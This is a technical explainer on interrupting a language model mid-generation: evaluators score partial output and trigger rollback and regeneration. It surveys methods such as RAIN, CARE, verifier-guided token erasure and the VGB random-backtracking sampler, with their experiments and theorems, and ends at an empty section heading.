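# Checking a language model's output as it is written, with rollback and regeneration

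## How an evaluator can interrupt a language model and make it try again

A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Ordinarily it can only add text, so it can contradict an earlier sentence but not delete it. Since about 2023, researchers have built systems that remove this restriction. In these systems, a second model, or a small trained layer attached to the first, scores the unfinished answer. If the score is low, the system erases the latest stretch of text and writes it again. Researchers call this backtracking, rewinding or rollback, among other names, and apply it to mathematics, code, factual accuracy and safety.

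The generator is the model that writes the answer, and the evaluator is the model or layer that scores it. An evaluator is called a verifier if it judges correctness and a guard if it judges safety. The prefix is the part of the answer written so far. Rollback means erasing the end of the prefix and restoring the generator to its earlier state. Regeneration means writing the erased part again.

### Writing one token at a time

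The generator works in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a question and the tokens already written, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it and repeats. In the notation of Xiao and Zhu (2026), in *Foundations of Large Language Models*, the log-probability of an answer y to a question x is a sum with one term per token:

log Pr(y | x) = Σᵢ log Pr(yᵢ | x, y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)

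Every term in the formula depends on all the earlier tokens, including any faulty ones, which the formula does not mark. A second attempt from the same prefix can produce different text if the generator draws tokens at random according to their probabilities. If it always takes the most probable token, it will write the same text again unless something else has changed.

Most language models are transformers, which use an operation called attention to draw information from the prefix. Each layer computes two lists of numbers for every token, a key and a value. To process a new token, the layer compares it with all the keys so far and uses the result to take a weighted mixture of the values. The keys and values of old tokens stay the same when new ones arrive, so inference software stores them in the key-value cache instead of recomputing them. It fills the cache for the whole question at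 once, then adds one entry per layer for each token of the answer.

This layout makes erasing easy because the entries follow the order of the text. Undoing the last ten tokens means dropping the last ten entries from every layer and resetting the position counter. In *SequenceMatch*, Cundy and Ermon (2023) trained a model that could delete its own tokens and described the overhead of doing so as negligible. Most of the added computation goes into generating text that is later discarded and running the evaluator.

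### Why an early mistake shapes what follows

If each token has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error in 500 tokens is 1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰, or about 39%. This calculation assumes that errors are independent, which is optimistic because an error in the prefix makes later errors more likely.

The best current measurement of this effect comes from Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*. They gave more than fifty models tasks with long answers that a program can compute in advance, such as the entries of a product of two matrices. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, later items were right only about half the time. Since this might just mean that hard questions produce errors throughout, they also edited the prefix, the part of the answer already written, and had the models write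 a later item again. For this they used a task in which each letter of a DNA sequence maps to its complement, so changing one item doesn't change the right answer for the next. Corrupting earlier items lowered accuracy more than fixing them raised it. The correctness of the whole prefix also mattered about twice as much as that of the last ten items. If this carries over to ordinary prose, a system that waits until many errors have accumulated and then erases only the last few words will recover little accuracy.

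An early explanation for why language models carry on from a mistake was that they commit to it. *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Zhang, Press and colleagues, 2023) found that ChatGPT and GPT-4, then the leading models, kept producing false claims to support wrong answers they had already given, even though they could identify 67% and 87% of their own mistakes, respectively. If so, the model has the knowledge it needs but is misled by the text it has already written, and erasing that text and starting again could help.

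Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026), in *From Architecture to Output*, took 111 erroneous answers, replaced the first wrong fact in each with the correct one, and let the model continue. The share of answers with a later error fell from 92.5% to 48.1%. But substituting a different wrong fact worked about as well, and when the researchers asked for the missing fact on its own, the models supplied it in only 2 of the 111 cases. For obscure facts like those tested, replacing the first error seems to reduce later errors, but a model that has to supply the replacement itself will probably produce another falsehood. The result may not extend to arithmetic slips or to things the model knows well.

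### The loop

Nearly all the systems follow the same cycle.

1. The generator writes a block, which may be a fixed number of tokens, a sentence or a reasoning step.
2. The evaluator takes in the question and the prefix, new block included, and returns a score.
3. If the score reaches a set threshold, the block stays and the generator starts on the next one.
4. If the score falls short, the system rolls back: it deletes the block, and sometimes earlier text as well, and cuts the key-value cache to match.
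5. The generator writes a replacement, which goes to the evaluator like any other block.
6. The system counts its rollbacks. Once the count reaches the retry limit, it stops rolling back and falls back on some other rule.

In an invented example, a user asks, "Pens come in packs of three at £2 a pack. What change do I get from £10 if I buy twelve?" The question is 30 tokens long, each block is one sentence, the threshold is 0.5 and the retry limit is three.

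| Block written | Score | Action | Tokens in cache afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve pens make four packs. | 0.96 | accept | 37 |
| Four packs cost £6. | 0.11 | roll back | 37 |
| At £2 each, that is £6. | 0.14 | roll back | 37 |
| Four packs at £2 cost £8. | 0.93 | accept | 46 |
| The change from £10 is £2. | 0.95 | accept | 55 |

If the £6 had stayed, the next sentence would very likely have given the change as £4, because the subtraction would have been correct but based on a wrong number. The third row shows a weakness of plain resampling. The generator restarted from the same prefix with the same probabilities and made the same mistake in different words.

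How much retries can help depends on the probability p that a fresh block would be good. If attempts are independent and the evaluator never errs, the chance that at least one of four attempts (the original and three retries) succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)⁴. That chance is 76% when p is 30%, and 8% when p is 2%, which is roughly the rate at which the models of Sadi and colleagues could supply the missing fact.

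### Where the designs differ

Methods differ most visibly in how often they check the output. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm in which a verifier scores the prefix after every token. *CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which presents a safety system, avoids this because it would take too much computation. The generator keeps its latest tokens in a buffer, hidden from the user, and the guard runs each time half a buffer of new text has been added, which is every 20 tokens with the 40-token buffer used in the main test.

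Saving compute is one reason to check larger blocks. Another is that judgements of larger blocks may be more reliable. Amit and colleagues tested whether a generator's own confidence separates its right items from its wrong ones. Within a single answer, many models scored between 0.45 and 0.7 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing. Confidence was a considerably better guide for whole lines than for single items. These results are for the generator's raw probabilities, not a trained evaluator, but they help explain why designers add an evaluator, and they give some reason to distrust judgements of very small pieces of text.

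The threshold determines whether the evaluator makes more false alarms, which reject good text, or more misses, which accept bad text. Raising it reduces misses but increases false alarms. False alarms add up in a long answer. An evaluator that wrongly rejects a good prefix 2% of the time will, over 50 independent checks, interrupt 64% of good answers at least once. A false alarm usually only wastes time, though the replacement may also be worse than the original. A miss leaves an error in the prefix, which the rest of the answer builds on.

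Systems also differ in how far they roll back. Botta and colleagues erase a fixed number of tokens, reasoning that removing only the last one may leave the generator stuck in a passage it cannot rescue. Hu and colleagues clear the whole buffer. Their guard runs twice per buffer, so some of the erased text has usually passed a check already. Erasing checked text makes sense when the problem began before the guard could recognise it. But rolling back too far discards good text, and the user will notice any rollback that reaches text already on the screen.

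Designers also have to decide how to make the new text differ from the old. The simplest method is to sample again at random. The algorithm of Botta and colleagues instead fills each erased position with the most probable token, because they had found that unusual prefixes cause errors and probable tokens return the generator to more familiar text. In the method that Hu and colleagues favour, the generator first writes a short criticism of the failed text, which then guides the new attempt.

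When retries run out, the generator in Botta and colleagues' algorithm continues without further rollbacks. Hu and colleagues cap the attempts, at five in their main test. Other rules are possible, such as keeping the best-scoring attempt or declining to answer. The choice matters because the evaluator has scored every attempt as bad by the time the limit is reached.

### What the evaluator has learned to predict

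An evaluator's training labels limit how useful it can be. These labels can mark a complete answer as right or wrong (outcome labels) or mark each step separately (step labels). A program can often assign outcome labels by comparing the final result with a known solution.

Outcome labels are easy to produce, but they also reward correct answers reached by luck. Xiao and Zhu give the example of solving 2x + 4 = 10 by reasoning that x must be half of 10, which is 5, and that 5 − 2 = 3. The answer is correct even though the argument is nonsense. Outcome labels also don't show where a bad answer went wrong, and a system needs that information to decide what to erase.

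The best-known collection of step labels comes from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, a 2023 OpenAI study. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues paid people to mark about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to mathematics problems as positive, negative or neutral, and used the labels only up to the first incorrect step. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) follows the same convention, explaining that after the first error it becomes unclear what a "correct" step would be.

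Lightman and colleagues then had evaluators choose among 100 finished solutions to each question from recent school and competition exams. The evaluator trained on step labels picked a correct solution 72.9% of the time, against 63.8% for the one trained on outcome labels. The two had different training sets, but the step-trained evaluator also did better in a smaller comparison where only the labels differed. These results are dated and concern choosing between complete answers, so they make it plausible that step labels help an evaluator that interrupts, but they don't test it.

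A step label can record either whether the step is correct or whether it is likely to lead to a good final answer, as Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) note in their survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*. In the second case, the evaluator approximates a value function, which is the expected final score of an answer that continues from this prefix. The usual way to obtain this second kind of label needs no human marking. A generator completes the answer many times from the step, and the label is the share of completions that reach the known solution. If 12 of 16 do, the label is 0.75.

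A step's correctness and its prospects can differ. In the pen problem, "twelve is two times six" is true but doesn't help solve the problem, so an evaluator of correctness would keep it, while an evaluator of prospects might send it back. A step with a small slip could still have excellent prospects if the generator nearly always repairs that slip a line later. Labels based on completions also depend on which generator wrote the completions, since a stronger or weaker one would have different chances of success.

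*Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains an evaluator to judge each step of an answer without using step labels. The evaluator writes out its reasoning, then a verdict on each step, then a verdict on the whole answer, and only the last verdict earns a reward. The idea is that where judging the whole answer correctly depends on following the steps, training will favour reasoning that follows them, making the step verdicts usable.

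### Judging only finished answers

Best-of-N is a simpler method that uses an evaluator without interrupting the generator. The generator writes N complete answers, and the system returns the one the evaluator scores highest. The evaluator never has to score a partial answer, but the generator finishes every answer, including those that went wrong in the first line.

In post-hoc repair, an evaluator checks the answer only after the generator has finished writing it. A model then edits the faulty passages or rewrites the whole answer. The evaluator can use the full context, including any later sentence that corrects an earlier one. In many settings, it is an open question whether interrupting the generator works better.

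### Two early systems

Cundy and Ermon let the generator correct itself, without a separate evaluator, by adding a backspace token to the vocabulary of Llama 2, a small open model of the time. The generator could then delete the previous token by producing a backspace. Because ordinary text contains no backspaces, they inserted random wrong tokens into some of the training text, each followed by a backspace and then the correct continuation. They also replaced the usual training objective, which only teaches a model to continue good text, with one that also penalises it for drifting away from text like the training data.

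The change of objective seems to have mattered more than the new token. On a measure of how closely generated text resembles human text, where higher is better, the model scored 0.85 with ordinary training, 0.84 with ordinary training plus backspace, and 0.91 with the full method, which combines backspace with the new objective. The researchers also planted wrong digits in solutions to arithmetic problems. In all four examples they show, the model deleted the wrong digits, though it did not always go on to the right answer.

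In *RAIN* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2023), a frozen model judges its own partial text and rewinds, without any training. The procedure is more elaborate than the basic loop because RAIN explores several continuations before committing to any. The generator first proposes short continuations of the text already settled. RAIN follows one of them, preferring continuations that have scored well, that the generator assigns high probability and that the search has seldom visited. At the end of that branch, the model answers a multiple-choice question about whether the text so far is harmful. "Harmless" counts as +1 and "harmful" as −1. RAIN asks the question twice, with the options swapped the second time, in case the model tends to choose option A regardless of content.

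RAIN then uses the score to update the running average of every continuation along the branch and, to a lesser degree, the averages of similar alternatives. It adds new continuations at the end of the branch, rewinds to the settled text and searches again. The search stops when the most-visited continuation has a high enough average, or after a maximum number of rounds. Either way, RAIN adds the most-visited continuation to the answer and starts a new search from there.

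For LLaMA 30B, an open model from early 2023 without safety training, the share of replies to sensitive questions that GPT-4 judged harmless rose from 82% to 97%, but generation took about four times as long. Sampling 500 complete replies and keeping the one the model rated highest reached only 88%. The smallest LLaMA, with 7 billion parameters, improved only from 64% to 69%. Its evaluations of its own text were correct 52% of the time, barely better than chance, compared with 81% for the 30-billion-parameter model.

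## Erasing a few tokens when a small verifier objects

RAIN slowed generation about fourfold because it explored many continuations before choosing one. Botta and colleagues tested a much lighter method. Their verifier is a single trained layer that checks the prefix after every token, using numbers the generator has already computed. They also worked out how much effort checking unfinished text could save in principle, which explains why one would check so often.

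### The ideal verifier

The theory deals with answers that must obey a fixed rule, such as "every bracket closes". The task is to produce any answer that obeys the rule and that the generator could have written, whether or not it is a likely one. An ideal process verifier takes a prefix s and returns

V(s) = 1 if some continuation of s gives a valid complete answer, and V(s) = 0 if none does.

Suppose a valid answer consists of exactly six correctly matched brackets. The prefix `([` passes because `([])()` completes it. The prefix `(]` fails because no later text can repair the mismatch. The prefix `((((` contains no mistake yet, but it also fails because four brackets are open and only two places remain. The verifier passes a prefix if a valid ending exists, even if the generator would almost never write that ending. A value function instead measures how well the generator is likely to do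 from that prefix.

### How much the ideal verifier can save

The simplest example has a single valid answer, a string of D zeros. The generator writes 0 or 1 at each position with equal probability, and each token it writes counts as one call.

Without a verifier for prefixes, the only obvious method is to write whole strings until one is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the expected number of attempts E satisfies E = 1 + (1 − p)E, because the first attempt always happens and the process starts over with probability 1 − p. So E = 1/p. A whole string is right with probability (1/2)ᴰ, so the method takes an average of 2ᴰ attempts of D calls each, or D × 2ᴰ calls.

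With the ideal verifier, the generator writes one token at a time. If the token is a 1, the generator discards it and tries again. Now p is 1/2, so on average each position takes two calls and the whole string takes 2D calls.

For a string of 20 zeros, that is 40 calls instead of 20,971,520. Whole-string rejection is wasteful because one wrong token discards all the right ones around it. But the gap depends on how rare valid answers are. If half of all strings were valid, whole-string rejection would need two attempts on average, which is also 2D calls. Token-by-token rejection can also make some valid answers more common than they should be. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) reduces this distortion by backtracking at random.

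Botta and colleagues also proved two theorems about how hard generation can be without a verifier. One shows that for some tasks, every algorithm needs a number of calls that grows exponentially with the answer's length, D. In their example, a valid answer has an even number of ones, and the generator has a hidden password of D − 1 bits. After any other prefix of that length, the generator adds a last bit that makes the number of ones odd. So only the password leads to a valid answer, and an algorithm can find it only by trying it.

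The other theorem shows that producing a valid answer can be NP-hard even when nothing about the generator is hidden, it can write every string, and a finished answer is easy to check. NP-hard means that a fast general method would also solve a huge class of problems for which nobody has found a fast method. The paper's example is choosing numbers from a list so that they add up to a given total.

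Neither theorem by itself shows that a verifier would help. An ideal verifier would be useless in the password task. Every prefix of D − 1 bits can be completed with a bit that makes the count even, so the verifier would accept them all, including those after which the generator never writes that bit. In the adding-up task it would help a great deal, because two checks per number would be enough to find the answer. But building such a verifier is as hard as solving the problem itself, so real systems have to use a trained approximation, and only experiments can show whether it is good enough.

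### The algorithm

The algorithm takes a prompt, a generator, a verifier, a maximum length, a quota Q and a stride B. Q is the retry limit, and B is the number of tokens each rollback erases.

1. Start with an empty answer.
2. Unless the answer has ended or reached the maximum length, sample one token from the generator and append it.
3. If no quota remains, go back to step 2. Otherwise run the verifier on the prompt and the prefix, new token included. If it accepts, go back to step 2.
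4. If it rejects, erase the last B tokens and reduce Q by one.
5. Fill the B empty places one at a time, each with the token that the generator rates most probable. Go back to step 2.

The trained verifier returns a number between 0 and 1 instead of a verdict, so the designer also has to choose a threshold.

If the stride is four and the verifier rejects the tenth token, the algorithm erases tokens 7 to 10, even though the verifier had accepted 7, 8 and 9. It then fills all four places with the most probable tokens, which is meant to keep the prefix close to what the generator would normally produce. This adds few extra tokens, at most the quota Q times the stride B, or 16 when both are four.

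A drawback of this design is that repeated rejections don't make the algorithm roll back any further. After refilling tokens 7 to 10, the algorithm samples token 11 and runs the verifier again. If the verifier rejects this too, the algorithm erases tokens 8 to 11. But the most probable tokens for places 8, 9 and 10 are the same as before, so only token 11 can change. A mistake at token 5 would remain after every rollback.

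### Matching brackets

For their controlled experiment, the researchers trained the generator, a six-layer transformer, from scratch on strings of 32 round and square brackets. Round brackets outnumbered square ones four to one in the training strings. The test prompts were the first 25 to 31 brackets of strings with the ratio reversed. The generator had learned the mostly round strings perfectly but sometimes failed on the test prompts.

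To train the verifier, they collected 441 prompts on which the generator had failed, and a program cut each answer at the first wrong bracket. They added 441 correct strings of matching lengths so that the verifier couldn't use length to tell the two groups apart. The verifier reads the generator's last-layer hidden state for the newest token, which is the list of 512 numbers that the layer computes for that token. It has two possible outputs and only 1,024 weights. It classified 93% of held-out strings correctly. In a plot of the hidden states, the incorrect strings fell into a few clusters, which may explain why such a small verifier works.

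Later work also uses hidden states. *HSRM* (2026) reads them at the end of each reasoning step to choose among finished answers, with no extra passes through the generator. However, *Speculative Probing* (2026) finds that the last token's hidden state isn't enough in some settings, and that a classifier that reads the whole sequence can do better there.

Botta and colleagues first tested rollback without the verifier. They took error-inducing prefixes, which stop just before a bracket the generator had got wrong, and forced a single erasure of varying length. With no erasure, the generator completed 33.1% of them correctly, and always choosing the most probable bracket made little difference (33.4%). Erasing one bracket raised the figure only to 36.6%, while erasing two, four and eight raised it to 43.8%, 59.1% and 79.0%. Retrying only the wrong bracket helped little, which is good evidence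 that the problem began earlier in the sequence.

Some of the gain behind the 79.0% figure probably came from replacing an unusual prompt with a more ordinary one, which a deployed system can't do to a user's question. The original prompts covered at least 25 of the 32 places, so erasing eight brackets always removed part of the prompt as well as the generator's own text.

The researchers then let the trained verifier decide when to roll back on error-inducing prefixes. Accuracy rose with both the quota and the stride:

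| Quota | Stride 2 | Stride 4 | Stride 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.421 | 0.500 | 0.604 |
| 2 | 0.457 | 0.634 | 0.762 |
| 4 | 0.518 | 0.762 | 0.921 |

To find out whether these rollbacks were necessary, they had the generator finish the prefixes the verifier had rejected, without interruption. At the best setting, it finished 51% correctly. They conclude that the rollbacks were needed, since accuracy with rollback was much higher. But an ideal verifier would accept any prefix that the generator can still complete correctly. By that definition, about half of the rejections were false alarms, though many may have been useful because the prefixes were risky.

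Error-inducing prefixes are a hard test because they are chosen for causing failures. On 10,000 new prompts of the same unusual kind, chosen without regard to failure, rollback with a quota and stride of four reduced the average number of errors from 240 to 179. Both figures use nucleus sampling, which here drew only from the most probable tokens that together held 90% of the probability. Without this cut-off, rollback reduced errors from 462 to 200. So the cut-off, which requires no extra computation, removed nearly half the errors by itself, and rollback removed a quarter of those that remained. Rollback did not make the answers noticeably less varied.

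Refilling with the most probable token was essential. When the researchers erased the same number of brackets but resampled them in the ordinary way, the generator made 246 errors, no fewer than without rollback. Other systems that erase text and simply resample it may also fail to reduce errors.

They also examined 225 mistakes that remained despite rollback. In every case the algorithm had already used up its quota, so they suggest a larger one. That may not be enough, because in the examples they print, the wrong bracket was the generator's most probable choice, often with a probability above 90%. A rollback that refills with probable tokens could easily produce it again.

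### Writing test cases for code

The more realistic experiment used CodeLlama, an open model from 2023 with 7 billion parameters. Each prompt contained a short Python function, with a made-up name such as `knk`, that adds an item to the end of a list. The model had to write eight test cases for the function. A correct one would be `knk([1], 2) == [1, 2]`. Its typical mistakes were putting the new item at the front of the list, or writing seven tests and then drifting into unrelated code.

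Each run requested 800 tests using 100 prompts. The score is the number of distinct correct tests divided by 800, so it measures variety as well as accuracy. Always choosing the most probable token scored only 0.013 because it kept producing the same tests.

The verifier was again a single layer, this time reading layer 27 of the generator's 32. The table gives average scores over five runs with standard errors, and the number of tokens generated per run where the researchers report it. All methods use the sampling settings that worked best without a verifier, and rollback uses a quota and stride of four. In block best-of-N, the generator writes N versions of each line, and a whole-line verifier picks one before the next line begins.

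| Method | Score | Tokens generated |
|---|---|---|
| No verifier | 0.660 ± 0.042 | 38,231 |
| Rollback, random verifier | 0.663 ± 0.027 | |
| Rollback, trained verifier | 0.714 ± 0.011 | 39,443 |
| Rollback, rule-based verifier | 0.719 ± 0.022 | |
| Block best-of-2 | 0.684 ± 0.038 | 39,364 |
| Block best-of-4 | 0.623 ± 0.036 | 65,496 |
| Block best-of-8 | 0.559 ± 0.038 | 122,933 |

The trained verifier added about 43 distinct correct tests per run while using 3% more tokens. The random verifier, a control, returns a random number in place of a judgement, so it triggers rollbacks without regard to the text. It tests whether rollback helps wherever it happens, since refilling with probable tokens changes the answer anyway. Its score of 0.663 suggests that rolling back at random points does not help. The control is imperfect because a verifier that rejects at random will tend to use up its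 quota early in the answer.

The improvement over the tuned baseline is also uncertain. The gap of 0.054 is only about 1.2 times its standard error, which five runs could produce by chance. Two further comparisons make the effect more believable. When function names contradicted what the functions do, such as `add` for the function that extends a list, the baseline fell to 0.606 while rollback stayed at 0.710. The other comparison loosened the sampling settings. With no cut-off on unlikely tokens, rollback raised the score from 0.504 to 0.639, and at a higher sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common still, it raised the score from 0.269 to 0.440. As with the brackets, rollback helped most where the sampling settings were poor, so someone who has already tuned them can expect a smaller improvement.

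A better verifier would add little here. The rule-based verifier, a program written for this task, scored only 0.719. Deeper networks with two, four or eight layers scored between 0.684 and 0.699, no better than the single-layer one. The choice of generator layer didn't matter much either. Of the 14 layers tried, 13 beat the baseline's average, but many did so by margins too small to mean much. Most of the remaining shortfall must come from the generator or from the algorithm's limited ability to correct it, since a verifier can reject a wrong test but can't make the generator write an additional one.

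### Rollback or several versions of each line

Block best-of-N does not need to erase accepted text, but it generates extra versions of every line, even when the first was fine. Rollback generates extra text only after a rejection. With eight versions per line, block best-of-N wrote about three times as many tokens as rollback and scored much lower.

Surprisingly, more choice made the results worse, probably because the score penalizes repetition. Always picking the line the verifier rates highest tends to produce the same safe kinds of line. Rohatgi and colleagues saw this clearly in a similar bracket task. Their 3,000 attempts gave 18 different correct answers when they chose the best of eight candidates for each bracket, but only one when they chose the best of 32. This weakness matters much less if a user needs only one correct test.

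The comparison with two versions per line is much closer. Rollback scored 0.030 higher for almost the same number of tokens, a difference well within the noise. The token counts slightly favour the block method because it stopped after the requested number of tests, while rollback continued into irrelevant text. But a computer can write several versions of a line at the same time, so counting tokens may exaggerate how long the block method takes.

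### Why it paid to roll back rarely

Botta and colleagues got better results by rejecting a prefix only when its score fell below 0.1 than by using 0.5, the natural threshold given that about half of the verifier's training examples were correct. The lower threshold raised the result from 0.676 to 0.714 in the main setting and from 0.334 to 0.440 at the higher temperature. But with a verifier that read the last layer instead, it lowered the result slightly, from 0.688 to 0.677.

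Caution helps because the algorithm allowed only four rollbacks in an answer of up to 384 tokens, with a check after each token. If a verifier wrongly rejected 4% of good prefixes, it would use up all four in roughly the first 100 tokens and leave the rest of the answer unprotected. A lower threshold misses more errors but saves the rollbacks for the clearest ones.

Raising the quota from four to ten did not solve this problem. The trained verifier's score fell from 0.714 to 0.692, a drop within the noise, and even the rule-based verifier gained nothing, at 0.717. The researchers suspect that needless rollbacks give an imperfect generator more chances to make mistakes. Lengthening the stride from four to ten, tested without a cut-off on unlikely tokens, didn't help either.

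On the error-inducing bracket prefixes, by contrast, larger quotas and strides helped a great deal. This makes sense because those prefixes had only a one-in-three chance of ending well, so even an unnecessary rollback risked little. Most prefixes in the code task were fine, and rewriting them could only waste computation or make them worse. The best settings therefore depend on how often the generator's partial output is already likely to fail, and a quota and stride tuned on one task may work badly on another.

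Both tasks are also very narrow. Every code prompt in training and evaluation tested the same list function, and only its name and the worked examples changed. The verifier may have learned to recognise mistakes with this function and little else. Training it also required a program that could find the first wrong token in each answer. Anyone with such a program could use it directly as the verifier, as the rule-based test did. No such program exists for ordinary prose, where a false statement may become recognisable only at the end of a sentence, when the word that made it false is already more than four tokens back.

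## Backtracking at random when the evaluator is imperfect

The algorithm of Botta and colleagues needs a threshold, a stride and a quota, and settings that suit one task can fail on another. Rohatgi and colleagues replaced all three with one random rule. Their algorithm, VGB (value-guided sampling with stochastic backtracking), adds or erases one token at a time, with odds that depend on the evaluator's scores. They proved that it tolerates errors of a constant factor in the evaluator's scores for unfinished text, which can ruin simpler methods on long answers. However, VGB takes many extra steps.

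### The target distribution

VGB does not look for the highest-scoring answer. It draws answers at random from a target distribution, in which the probability of a complete answer y is

Pr\*(y) = Pr(y) × w(y) / Z

Here Pr(y) is the generator's probability of writing y, w(y) is a reward weight of zero or more, and Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. All three also depend on the question, which I omit to keep the formulas short. If w is 1 for correct answers and 0 for the rest, the target is the distribution you would get by running the generator repeatedly and keeping only the correct answers. For graded rewards, a common choice is w(y) = exp(r(y)/β), where r is the reward and a smaller β favours high rewards more strongly.

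Sampling from the target preserves the generator's variety. If the generator writes one correct answer twice as often as another, the target does too.

In this notation, the value function at a prefix s is the average weight of the answers that continue from it:

V(s) = E[w(y) | y begins with s]

With weights of 0 and 1, this is the chance that the generator will finish correctly.

A system with exact values would never need to backtrack. It could use one-way generation, choosing each next token t with probability proportional to Pr(t | s) × V(st), where st is the prefix s followed by t, and its finished answers would follow the target exactly. In practice the system has only a trained estimate of V, written V̂ below, and one-way generation cannot undo a choice caused by a wrong estimate.

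### How small errors build up

In the paper's simplest example, the generator writes D letters, choosing a, b or c with equal probability each time, and an answer is valid if it contains no c. The target is therefore a random string of a's and b's. A prefix of h letters without a c has value (2/3)ᴰ⁻ʰ, since each remaining letter avoids c with probability 2/3. The evaluator slightly overestimates the value of prefixes that end in a, multiplying the correct value by 1 + ε, and is right for all others.

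One-way generation then writes a with probability (1 + ε)/(2 + ε) instead of 1/2. For an error of 10%, that is 52.4%. A 100-letter answer will have about 2.4 too many a's on average, which is hard to notice because the count normally varies by about 5. A 10,000-letter answer will have about 238 too many, while the normal variation is only about 50, so almost every answer is visibly skewed. The excess grows in proportion to D but the variation only in proportion to √D, so the total variation distance, the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, is at least a constant times ε√D until it nears its maximum of 1.

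In the second example, the evaluator lags one token behind. The generator writes zeros and ones with equal probability, and each 1 multiplies an answer's weight in the target distribution by e (about 2.72), so 73% of the target's digits are ones. The evaluator returns the correct value of the prefix without its last token, which is always within a factor of two of the current prefix's value. But because it gives both candidates for the next digit the same score, one-way generation writes ones only half the time, just as it would without an evaluator.

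Scores would often come this late in prose. They can't help choose the next token, but they do contain information about the previous one, which a system can use only if it can backtrack.

### The rule

At a prefix s, VGB gives a weight to each possible move:

- erasing the last token has weight V̂(s);
- adding the token t has weight Pr(t | s) × V̂(st).

It picks a move with probability proportional to these weights. At the empty prefix it can only add, and at a complete answer it can only erase. In the version that Rohatgi and colleagues analyse, it also stays put with probability 1/2 at each step, a standard way to guarantee that the walk settles into a stable long-run pattern.

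In the three-letter example with two-letter answers and exact values, the prefix "a" has value 2/3, "aa" and "ab" have value 1, and "ac" has value 0. At "a", erasing the letter has weight 2/3, moving to "aa" or "ab" has weight 1/3 × 1 = 1/3 each, and moving to "ac" has weight 0. The weights add up to 4/3, so when VGB moves, it erases the letter with probability 1/2 and goes to "aa" or "ab" with probability 1/4 each. VGB stays put half the time, so the overall probabilities of these moves are half as large.

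With the late evaluator from the second example, the same rule erases a 0 in 65% of moves and a 1 in only 41%. The score comes too late to affect which digit is chosen, but it makes the rule more likely to erase a bad one.

VGB uses no threshold to separate good prefixes from bad ones. It often erases good text, and it can erase any amount by stepping back several times in a row.

### Why exact final rewards matter

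If the evaluator overrates "a", giving it a value of 1 instead of 2/3, one-way generation starts with "a" 60% of the time. VGB also moves from the empty prefix to "a" 60% of the time, but it then steps back with probability 0.6, compared with 0.5 from "b". The overestimate therefore makes VGB more likely both to move to "a" and to step back from it.

These two effects cancel exactly in the long run. The time the walk spends at any point is proportional to the total weight of the links to its neighbours, and the link between s and st has weight Pr(st) × V̂(st), where Pr(st) is the generator's probability of writing st from the start. A complete answer y has only one link, back to its prefix, with weight Pr(y) × V̂(y). If V̂(y) is the true reward weight w(y), this is the target probability apart from the constant Z. Errors in the values of unfinished prefixes change the total time spent on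 unfinished text, but not the relative time spent at each complete answer. In the two-letter example, the walk spends equal time at each of the four valid answers despite the evaluator's error.

If the evaluator must also estimate the final rewards, its estimates replace w(y) and the walk converges to the wrong distribution, however long it runs. VGB is therefore best suited to tasks such as writing code with tests, where a program can check a finished answer but an unfinished one is hard to judge. It is less suited to essays because a program can't reliably check a finished essay.

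Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published a similar walk in 1989 to show how rough estimates of the number of solutions to a problem could be used to sample solutions almost uniformly at random. VGB generalises the walk to generators that are more likely to produce some answers than others, and to rewards that are not just yes or no.

### Why the walk is slow

The value of a prefix is the average of the values of its one-token extensions, weighted by the generator's probabilities. If the values are exact, the weights for moving forward therefore add up to V(s), which is also the weight for stepping back. So when it doesn't pause, VGB steps back half the time at every unfinished, nonempty prefix it reaches.

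The walk therefore moves forward or back as if by coin toss, and after n moves it is typically only about √n tokens from where it started. It takes D² moves on average to first reach a complete answer of D tokens. For 1,000 tokens, that is a million moves, even with a perfect evaluator and a generator that makes no mistakes.

### What the theorems guarantee

The main theorem makes two assumptions: the final rewards are exact, and the estimated value of every unfinished prefix is within a factor of 1 + ε of the true one. It says that after about

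D² × (1 + ε)⁴ × log(1/δ)

steps, ignoring some logarithmic factors, VGB is at a complete answer with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)D). Given that it is, the distribution of that answer is within total variation distance δ of the target.

The error ε doesn't have to be small. An evaluator that may be wrong by a factor of two multiplies the number of steps by at most 16 and does not limit the final accuracy, whereas in one-way generation even a 10% error eventually dominates. However, the walk often stops on unfinished text, so it may have to run about D times, for a total of about D³ steps. Making it pause longer at complete answers reduces the total to about D². The theorem counts steps, and each step requires scoring every possible next token. With a large vocabulary, the system has to sample candidates instead, which takes longer the more the target distribution differs from the generator's.

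Few trained evaluators will be within a fixed factor of the truth on every prefix. A second theorem assumes only that they are accurate on average. At each length, V̂/V and V/V̂ must both average at most 1 + ε over prefixes drawn from the target distribution. The theorem does not require exact final rewards, but its guarantee is much weaker. After about D⁵(1 + ε)⁶/δ⁴ steps, VGB returns a random point on its path. With probability at least 1 − δ, an answer drawn from the target distribution has a probability under VGB of at least δ/(48D(1 + ε)²) times its probability under the target.

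For 32 tokens, ε = 1 and δ = 0.1, such an answer could be up to 61,440 times rarer than it should be. This guarantee is poor in practice, and D⁵ alone is already 33 million. But the rarity factor grows only in proportion to the length, whereas in both examples above, one-way generation with errors of a fixed size can make half of the target's answers exponentially rare. If VGB sometimes produces good answers, a system can run it repeatedly and keep the best result.

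It is also unclear whether ordinary training satisfies even the weaker assumption. Designers usually train an evaluator on text that the generator wrote, so training can be expected to produce low error on that text. Rohatgi and colleagues constructed a case in which the evaluator is almost perfect on average over the generator's own text, yet no algorithm relying on its scores can reproduce the target. This can happen because the target may favour text that the generator almost never writes, and an evaluator can be useless on that text while its average error stays low.

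### Stopping at the first complete answer

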